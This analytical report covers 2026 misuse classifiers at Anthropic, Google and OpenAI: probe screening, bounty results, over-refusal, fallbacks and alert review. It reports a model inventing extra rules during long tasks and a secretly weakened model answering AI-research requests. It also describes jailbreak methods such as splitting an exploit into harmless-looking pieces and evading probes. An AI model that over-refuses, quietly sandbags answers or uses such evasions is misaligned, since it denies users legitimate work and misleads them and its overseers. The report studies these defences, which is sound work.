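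Only part of the saving came from the two-stage layout. The first two-stage system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but Anthropic attributes a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone. Newer small models performed better for the computation they used, which would also have helped a developer that had done no rehearsal.

A two-stage system causes slightly more delay than a probe alone and less than running a classifier on every exchange. The probe runs alongside the main model, so only the escalated exchanges, about one in 18, may have to wait for another model.

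An attacker can avoid the stronger classifier by keeping the probe's score low. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned about this when they first tried probes as a screen. In their tests, the two-stage systems sometimes did better than the strong classifier alone, because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. However, the attacks came from people who had been trying to beat other classifiers.

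Anthropic has since paid testers to attack the finished system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, which the company defines as an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the 2025 system, a rate that would give three or four in 198,000. Finding only one is encouraging, but one is too few to show that the new system is harder to beat than the exchange classifier, where testers found two in 226,000 attempts. It is safer to conclude that Anthropic greatly reduced the computation the classifiers need without making them noticeably weaker, although expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage system, with much effort and automated tools.

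### Similar designs at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed nearly the same system for a different danger. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower cut-off, flags it if the score is above a higher one, and sends only the uncertain requests in between to a language model.

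The combination worked best when the language model classified about 8 percent of cases. Its weighted error score was then lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. A cheaper setting, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Gemini 2.5 Flash on everything, still scored slightly better than Flash alone. The score counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, which is sensible when nearly all requests are harmless.

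A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed a few harmful lines. When Kramár and colleagues instead used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, the miss rate fell to 3 percent. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but training then required 22 times as much computation.

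Google's design checks only what the user sends, so it doesn't have to interrupt an answer. But it cannot use the answer to uncover a disguised request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier can. The probe is weak against attacks designed to evade it. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the team's chosen probe missed 42 percent of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Guided by this research, Google has nevertheless put probes into user-facing Gemini products.

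OpenAI's screening for biological risks also has two tiers, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who draw on its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier first determines whether the content relates to biology. A second check, which uses more compute, runs only if it does.

Judging a request's topic is easier than judging its intent. A first tier that looks for biology, for example, would still flag an attack disguised as a legitimate biology question. The drawback is that the developer also runs the expensive check on harmless biology requests, such as students' homework. Biology may be a small share of a general audience's requests. But if it made up 80 percent of a biotech company's requests, the illustrative costs above would give 0.1 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.1 percent for that customer, and most of its requests could face the extra delay.

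### How much of this needed live blocking

As far as the published work shows, very little of the progress on these safeguards depended on deploying them. The drop in refusals from 44 to 1.7 percent, which made the classifiers usable, was achieved in the laboratory. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also developed screening with probes there, testing it on older Claude models with synthetic training data. Google's team likewise worked with curated examples and user traffic from which it had removed personal information.

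Live experience doesn't seem to have motivated the new design either. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues justify it with the 23.7 percent and the 0.38 points, both of which Anthropic knew before it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The two kinds of attack that led to the exchange classifier came from adversarial testing. The paper's appendix of lessons from "classifier iteration and deployment" advises developers to test the whole system for bugs, keep using human testers, give those testers sample questions, and recompute activations during training instead of storing them. All four lessons come from development or red-teaming.

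Paid attackers testing a working system exposed the bug before any customer depended on that system, though one might have expected the bug to surface only in live use. During the test of the first prototype, a tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had worked, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after it had flagged the answer. A test on stored conversations would have missed this fault.

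Real traffic gave a more accurate refusal rate than public data. Anthropic had set the cut-offs of its 2025 classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On production traffic, the first three systems in the table refused between 0.036 and 0.073 percent. The public data had given the right order of magnitude but overstated the refusal rate by up to a factor of three. A developer also needs its own customers' requests to measure the share of traffic that a probe escalates, because the cost of a two-stage system depends on that share. But shadow deployment supplies both the refusal rate and the escalation rate, and Anthropic used it for this purpose with the final system.

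Live blocking could still reveal extra computation and delay that do not show up in a shadow run. A customer who gets a refusal may reword the request and try again, and every attempt uses computation. But at a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, even ten retries per refusal would add only 0.5 percent to the number of requests. Delay is more likely to be significant. A classifier in shadow mode does not have to hold back text while it works, so users never experience the pause that a live one might cause. A developer could measure that pause on a small part of its traffic without refusing any requests.

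The saving in computing cost is weak evidence for live blocking as rehearsal, because Anthropic could have achieved nearly all of it through research, paid testers and a month of shadow deployment. A developer that waited to begin live blocking would still have needed to start that work early, since a year passed between the 23.7 percent estimate and the 1 percent one.

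## Blocked legitimate requests and user complaints

In shadow deployment, the classifiers in Anthropic's January 2026 system would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with classifiers that covered far more subjects. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained.

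### The safety margin

Because its classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. They therefore also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this group of requests the safety margin.

Anthropic has published the boundaries it was aiming for in cybersecurity. Many security tasks are dual use (both attackers and defenders need them), so the company sorted them by how much they favour the attacker.

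| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests of a client's systems, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
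| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

The margin protects against the classifier's mistakes, because a harmful request that scores somewhat too low is still blocked. It also weakens some jailbreaks. If an attacker finds a wording that gets just past the boundary, the model will answer requests in the margin, which are of little use for an attack, but the dangerous ones remain blocked.

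Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations may use, and Anthropic considers it better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. In biology, the company went further and blocked almost all requests, because it was no longer certain that its narrow weapons classifiers were enough. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Programmers and office workers therefore got the model sooner, but the blocking mostly affected biologists.

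Many of these blocks resulted from policy and were not, strictly speaking, classifier errors. If Anthropic decides to block nearly all biology, a classifier that stops a pupil's question about evolution is working as intended. This distinction matters when interpreting later claims of improvement, because a developer can reduce over-refusal either by making the classifier more accurate or by permitting more.

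### Fallback instead of refusal

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps normally fall back to a weaker model and tell the user. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8, but by August flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted each block as a failure. So on about 38 percent of the questions, the classifiers blocked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

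Companies that connect their own software to the model receive a refusal unless they switch on the fallback to another model. An anonymous tester who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, received an error message and warned that one such error can halt a larger job in which several AI agents work together. Fallbacks can also go unnoticed. Claude Code recorded the change of model in a separate log, so outside evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

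Because a fallback to a weaker model makes each false positive less disruptive for users, a developer can set a wider safety margin than it could with refusals. The method is safe only if the weaker model is not too dangerous in the blocked subject. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, gives users no more help with cybersecurity than Opus 4.8 does, since the classifiers intervened throughout its tests of cyber ability. Biologists get less from a fallback, because they want the stronger model for work that the weaker one does less well.

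### How often the classifiers intervened

On launch day, Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Those sessions must have taken place before general release, and early customers may have asked for different things than the public did. The remaining sessions, less than 5 percent, also include justified fallbacks, so this share is not a false positive rate, although a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief interpreted it as one.

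Outside testers found higher rates. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a ten-test index, got answers from Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the index's tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures can all be correct because each depends on how much biology and security work the test contains.

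The model's own training contributed very little to the blocking of legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of them, or 0.59 percent with the standing instructions it receives on Claude.ai. The test was run without the classifiers, so these rates understate how often a biology student would have been blocked.

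The anonymous tester's results, published as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, come closer to that experience. The tester took 120 questions from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions, and asked Fable 5 each one in a fresh session. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36 percent, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
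| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one in biology about natural selection in giraffes and one in chemistry about how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components.

The 36 percent block rate means little by itself because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. Without the mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions, included as a check, the rate would have been 57 percent (43 of 75). The tester also concluded that the classifiers block school biology more readily than virology, but 15 questions per subject are too few to establish that. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear in about one such test in ten. The school biology result is solid enough on its own, because 15 blocks out of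 15 would be very unlikely if the classifiers let even a third of such questions through. That result agrees with what Anthropic said it was doing, so the test mainly shows how wide the margin was in practice.

None of the 15 computer security questions triggered a block, although Vals AI found near-total refusal in that field. This is probably because exam questions test knowledge, which Anthropic meant to allow, whereas Vals AI set practical tasks.

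### Why averages mislead

Rates per request and rates per session can describe the same system and leave very different impressions. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of requests, each independently of the others, and a session contains 100 requests. The chance of at least one wrong block in the session is

1 − 0.9995^100 = 0.049

or about 4.9 percent. One error in 2,000 requests therefore means that one session in 20 contains an error. (The 0.05 percent comes from the older, narrower classifiers, so its closeness to Anthropic's 5 percent for Fable 5 is a coincidence.) Long sessions, such as those in which an agent works on a program for hours, have more chances to go wrong than short ones.

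In reality, however, errors are not independent. Take 1,000 sessions, 50 of which contain a fallback. If the fallbacks occurred at random, a person with 20 sessions a month would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one, and almost everybody would regard them as an occasional nuisance. Now suppose that 40 of the sessions belong to biologists and security staff, and all 40 trigger a fallback. The other ten fallbacks occur in the remaining 960 sessions, a rate of about 1 percent. The average is still 5 percent, but a small group cannot use the model for its work while most users hardly notice the classifiers.

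The Vals AI results follow the second pattern. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but its score on the science questions fell by almost 38 points.

Security staff reported the same problem in their own work. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response and basic forensics tasks to Opus 4.8. The practitioner in SecurityBrief described similar trouble with CVEs, the standard reference numbers for known software flaws. Anthropic classes incident response as benign and meant the classifiers to allow it, so Lee seems to have run into classifier errors as well as a cautious policy. Neither report includes a count of the affected requests.

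### The biology update of August 2026

On 7 August, Anthropic announced new biology classifiers for Fable 5. It had worked on them for several weeks, in these steps:

1. It rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and added detailed exceptions for benign uses.
2. It asked a range of experts, inside and outside the company, to comment on the changes.
3. It prepared new training data based on the revised rules.
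4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research, while letting more benign ones through.

In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. People who want to interpret a lab result, understand a symptom or study for an exam should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research.

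The reduction was large partly because the original classifier blocked almost all of biology, so exempting common health questions removed many blocks at once. Anthropic has described the 85 percent cut in two ways. In August it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. The launch post for the next model, *Made with Fable 5.1*, applies it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If researchers account for many of the fallbacks, an 85 percent cut in the narrower group would mean a smaller cut overall.

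It is hard to tell how much live use contributed to the update. Fable 5 had been publicly available for about 40 days, with an interruption in June. Anthropic requires customers of its most capable models to let it store their traffic for 30 days, partly, it says, to find and reduce false positives. Real traffic can show which harmless subjects come up most often and therefore which exceptions matter. But Anthropic could have carried out all five steps without blocking anyone, and it attributes the feedback on the new rules to experts, not customers. Running the broad classifier in shadow mode on an older model, or briefly testing it on a set of exam questions, would have shown that it blocked school biology questions.

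### The cybersecurity cuts in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and claimed in a post that it had 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Later, the post gives the figure as around 60 percent fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. These are different quantities, because an intervention can be justified or mistaken.

Part of the reduction in interventions came from a change in what Anthropic permits. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic has not published how much of the reduction this change explains. In a hypothetical example, the old classifiers intervened 100 times, including 25 times over finding vulnerabilities in source code, and the new ones intervened 40 times. The rule change would then account for 25 of the 60 interventions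 that disappeared. Better classification would account for the other 35, a 47 percent cut in the 75 interventions that the rule change didn't affect.

Anthropic's decision to permit more requests may have been right, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about flaws, and that blocking makes little sense when many available models can find the same flaws. It kept the block on searching compiled programs, which attackers without the source code depend on more than defenders do.

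After outside researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but, the company admitted, flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic measured the 60 percent reduction against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If those included the stricter classifier, some of the reduction only reversed an increase from two months earlier.

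A separate test gives better evidence of real progress. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how often each set of classifiers would block them. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of two less capable Claude models. Anthropic had always meant to allow work such as secure coding and incident response, so the new permission probably explains little of this result. The result does depend on the language model's judgement of what counts as defensive.

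Fable 5.2 came out in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Combined with the earlier cuts, that would leave cybersecurity blocks at 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of their former level and biology blocks at 0.15 × 0.6 = 9 percent. These figures are rough because the company measured the cuts on different products and kinds of request. Most biology research was still blocked.

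### What Anthropic published about missed requests

Blocking fewer requests is an improvement only if the classifiers do not start to miss more harmful ones. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers on a set of harmful examples and reported that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they scored at or near the maximum. This is reassuring about straightforward requests, but a test with scores that high cannot show whether a new version is slightly worse at the hard cases.

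Anthropic also used an automated attacker that can send up to 400 messages, detect when the classifiers block it, and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws. They found no universal jailbreak, but in ten sessions they split an attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions they produced a working exploit, using a weaker model for the steps that turned the pieces into an attack. Fable 5.1's classifiers correctly allowed each piece under Anthropic's rules, so a miss rate would not count this kind of failure. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do comparable work unaided,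 in which case the testers gained little from Fable 5.1.

There is much less information on biology. Anthropic said of the August update only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and gave no miss rate. It claimed that the safeguards for Fable 5.2 were as robust as before. The company does publish a detection rate for a system that monitors conversations without blocking them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this system finds 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The same comparison for the blocking classifiers, before and after each update, would show whether they missed more harmful content as false positives fell.

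### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, on requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. The model still answered these requests, with no fallback and no notice to the user, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective. The company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page technical document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

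*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the reaction began within hours of the release. Critics objected that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and take it for the model's best. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling for his work to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's.

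On 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats, but it didn't say how many more. Making the restriction visible may itself add some. Users who see a block, rather than a quietly weakened answer, know when to try another wording, and the classifier then has to cover the rewordings too.

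This restriction is a borderline case of a misuse safeguard. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) cites reporting by Wired that its purpose was to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build rival systems. But the episode matters to any developer that hopes to learn from live use. Users cannot report a false positive they cannot see, so hiding a safeguard prevents the developer from collecting the information a practice run is supposed to provide. The critics were also reacting to a document, and they mostly objected to the restriction's secrecy. Anthropic could have learned of that objection by showing the paragraph to a few dozen researchers before the launch.

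The secrecy also made later complaints harder to interpret. In November, users with long machine-learning projects again suspected that Claude was obstructing them. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work. He attributed part of the trouble to excessive caution, in which the model makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. If he is right, some of these users were blaming a fault in the model on a safeguard that Anthropic had withdrawn in June.

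### OpenAI's wrongly flagged users

OpenAI had similar problems in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in that area. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber abilities. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

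The checks initially applied to whole accounts, so a developer flagged by mistake could lose the stronger model for unrelated work as well, and had to verify their identity through OpenAI's trusted-access programme to get it back. An error rate per request would greatly understate this burden, because one error affects every request that follows. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, since trusted access would not suit everyone.

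Users were notified late about the change of model. When OpenAI published its explanation, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, and the other products were to follow within days. In a forum post, *Ask HN* (2026), one user described noticing on 12 February that the answers had become slower and felt different, then finding in the logs that they came from GPT-5.2. This one post doesn't show how many other users had the same experience but didn't check their logs.

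A personal blog post, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), counts at least ten substantive complaints on the tool's public issue tracker between April and July, many from security staff and system administrators. One user reported that a false positive had blocked the identity check itself. The blogger infers from the complaints that words such as "token" and "payload", which are common in both ordinary programming and attacks, trigger the false positives. OpenAI has not published how its classifier works.

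The same post describes a fault in a related system, which reviews the actions an AI agent takes on the user's behalf. After an update on 9 July, the system treated routine uploads of code to a private repository as data theft. OpenAI restored the old version four days later. Developers upload code this way many times a day, so a test that replayed ordinary work before the release should have caught the error. Users found it because OpenAI had missed it, which does not show that live use is the best way to find such errors.

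OpenAI has not published a false positive rate that can be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* already covers a model at the Critical level, but it still describes the systems as "being calibrated" and warns that they may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

### Complaints as evidence and as pressure

Developers learned some things from these complaints that would have been hard to learn in a laboratory. Lee could say which parts of his working day the classifiers interrupted, which a test set of exam questions leaves out. Evaluators found they could no longer tell which model they were measuring. Developers can also learn from complaints how much a false positive matters to the person affected, and whether that person will accept a weaker model or go elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla,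 whose company routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

Perla's remark also best illustrates the danger. Customers who leave cost the developer money, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. Complaints reveal only harmless requests that were blocked, such as a biologist's question, because attackers don't report harmful requests that get through. A developer that adjusts its classifiers in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, even if nobody there intends to sacrifice safety for sales. Anthropic's announcements are similarly one-sided, giving precise percentages for the reduction in blocks but mostly general assurances about robustness.

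Anthropic loosened its blocks on school biology, medical questions and the search for flaws in source code, where it had arguments that the risk was low. But through November it kept blocking most biology research, break-in testing and exploit writing, even though professionals in those fields had some of the strongest reasons to complain. The defensive-traffic test and the automated attacker together suggest that the cybersecurity classifiers improved without becoming easier to beat. Outsiders cannot tell whether the biology classifiers became more accurate or only more permissive, because Anthropic has published how much less often they block requests but not how much misuse they miss.

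## The work of monitoring flagged use

When a classifier blocks a request, the developer still doesn't know who sent it, what else that customer has asked, or whether the classifier made a mistake. Finding out takes human reviewers as well as software. Reviewers can read only a limited number of alerts a day, so the amount of misuse they find depends heavily on the filters that determine which alerts they see.

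### The path of an alert

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an alert from May 2026 that went through every step. A biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system.

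Flags like this one can come from a live classifier, from offline monitoring, or from outside the company. In 2025 Anthropic was paying firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model.

Anthropic's 2024 plan describes an automated second look and human review for flagged use. In August 2025, Anthropic described a dedicated threat intelligence team that investigates the most sophisticated cases. In the grant application case, the company was worried because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute. It opened an investigation even though the classifier seemed to have blocked every related exchange.

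The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its location by sending traffic through the United States and used a service that did not store conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. It also used what it learned to update its safeguards. In other cases, it wrote new detection rules based on a group's habits to recognise the same people under a new name.

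The operator returned within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and he had changed it to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a fix for over-refusal.

A shadow deployment could have flagged the grant application too. But it would not have refused any requests, so the operator would have had no reason to build a way around refusals, and Anthropic would not have learned his method. This case is better evidence that live blocking is useful practice than anything in the classifiers' development.

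Deciding whether to ban an account can require a difficult judgement. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and the same research could lead to a vaccine. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun is uncomfortable that companies must make such value judgements without democratic oversight.

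### How many alerts reach a person

Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests a day, ten of them seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the others. These figures are invented, though 0.05 percent matches the refusal rate of Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers.

Real cases flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

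About one alert in 560 is real. If each takes five minutes to read, a day's alerts take 417 hours, which would occupy about 70 people reading for six hours each. Most of what they read would come from students, biologists and security engineers. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred alerts in a row may well dismiss the real one too.

To cut false alarms to 50 a day by improving the first classifier, the developer would have to make it wrongly flag no more than one harmless request in 200,000, while keeping its computing needs low enough to run it on all traffic. One advantage of a second filter is that it processes about 5,000 requests instead of 10 million, so the developer can use far more computing power on each.

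The table assumes that the second filter keeps 90 percent of the real cases it receives.

| False alarms dismissed by second filter | False alarms left | Real cases left | Share of alerts that are real | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second filter | 5,000 | 9 | 0.2% | 417 hours |
| 90% | 500 | 8.1 | 1.6% | 42 hours |
| 99% | 50 | 8.1 | 14% | 5 hours |
| 99.9% | 5 | 8.1 | 62% | 1 hour |

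The second filter has to dismiss about 99 percent of the false alarms before one person can read the rest. This is hard because these 5,000 requests are the harmless ones that look most like misuse. The filter also dismisses some real misuse, so the two stages together catch 81 percent of harmful requests instead of 90 percent.

A second filter will do better if it has information the first one lacked, such as the rest of the conversation, the customer's line of work or the age of the account. Grouping alerts by account also helps. If the 5,000 false alarms come from 1,000 accounts, a reviewer has 1,000 files to open. The monitor has dozens of chances to detect an attacker who needs dozens of answers, unless the attacker has found a wording that gets past it every time.

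In 2026, Anthropic described its own monitoring system as having a false positive rate of 1 percent, twenty times the rate in this example. On 10 million harmless conversations a day, it would produce 100,000 false flags, and later filters would have to remove 99.95 percent of them to leave 50. Such a system is useful for selecting conversations for a classifier that uses more compute, but it would produce too many false flags to send straight to human reviewers.

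The detection rate is harder to measure than the false alarm rate, because nobody knows how many harmful requests there were. In 2025, Anthropic planned to run its monitors on traffic from a programme that rewards testers for getting past its classifiers. It could then count how many of the successful attempts the monitors caught. This test doesn't require ordinary customers' traffic, but the testers may behave differently from people trying to avoid detection.

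### Misuse in harmless-looking pieces

The calculation assumes that a harmful request looks harmful when read alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports a counterexample from Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then later asks about remote access, or about what security tools can detect, in another. Either question could come from a system administrator, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

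Anthropic found several groups making harmful requests that looked innocent. An Iranian threat actor who built phishing pages and spying software split the projects into innocent-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once he spread the work over later, smaller sessions. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to help get European goods past trade controls, and his requests for price quotes and supplier names looked like ordinary office work.

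Stolen API keys cause a similar problem. A thief's requests come from a legitimate company's account, and each may resemble what that company's programmers ask. The theft can be detected only by comparing the account's recent behaviour with its past behaviour.

A monitor that deletes each exchange after reading it cannot compare that exchange with later ones. Storing the data makes comparison possible and can also reduce false alarms. Suppose that in a given month one account in 100 asks about weaknesses in another company's software, and one in 100 asks how to avoid detection. Flagging every account that asks either question would catch about 2 percent of accounts. Flagging only those that ask both would catch one in 10,000 if the two interests were unrelated. The true number would be much higher because professional security testers routinely ask both, so the monitor still has to use other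 signs, such as whose software the questions are about.

### The 30-day rule

Many business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. In June 2026 Anthropic replaced this with 30-day retention of all traffic for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* cites an Anthropic report in which the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

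Anthropic's reason for retaining data was that sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. Help Net Security points out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) that the company has not explained why it chose 30 days. If a novice spread his questions about a biological weapon evenly over three months, a 30-day store would never hold more than about a third of them. It would be more useful in a case like one of Anthropic's, in which a thief used a stolen key for about three weeks.

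Customers in regulated industries mostly accepted the security argument but objected to who would be reading the data. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the training and clearance. If Anthropic held the data, these firms would also have to notify their clients and rewrite contracts.

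OpenAI kept offering zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. In August it previewed a system that it said could find risks across conversations without access to sensitive customer data. It was also testing a method that would hide prompts from OpenAI while its models processed them.

On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company repeated that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, but promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the most capable models it sold to the public, until the new system was ready. The public beta opened on 23 November, so for up to twelve weeks Anthropic gave up stored data from these customers that it considered necessary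 for effective detection.

The June rule still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

### Review by the customer

Under the new system, a company still keeps its Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for patterns and creates a "Safety Case" if it finds one. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that each case records the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The company's security staff investigate and report back to Anthropic.

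| | 30-day rule of June 2026 | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic | The customer |
| Who reviews a flagged conversation | Anthropic's staff | The customer's security staff |
| What Anthropic can see | Prompts and answers | An alert and metadata (data about the conversations, without their content) |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that the cloud provider operates the safeguards on Amazon's Bedrock service and on Google's cloud. The customer still does the human work.

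The customer's staff have some advantages as reviewers. They know whether a colleague has permission to test the company's defences, while Anthropic could only guess. They also have a strong incentive to stop a thief who is using the company's key. The system also flags AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, and the company is usually the first victim of those agents.

But most of these companies will get little practice. In the example above, a bank that sends 1 percent of the traffic would get about one false alarm every two days after a good second filter, and a real case about every 12 days. A smaller company that sends 1,000 requests a day would see a real case roughly once in three years. A central team would see eight real cases a day. These figures assume that misuse is spread evenly over customers, which it surely isn't. Even so, if the work is divided among many companies,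 few reviewers will learn what misuse looks like.

Reviewers may also have difficulty reading the evidence. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the system stores its safety records in a protected form that even the customer's staff cannot read directly. Staff probably have to look up the flagged transcripts in the company's own logs. Exame also reports that on Anthropic's own platform the system covers ordinary requests to the model but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of agents hosted by Anthropic.

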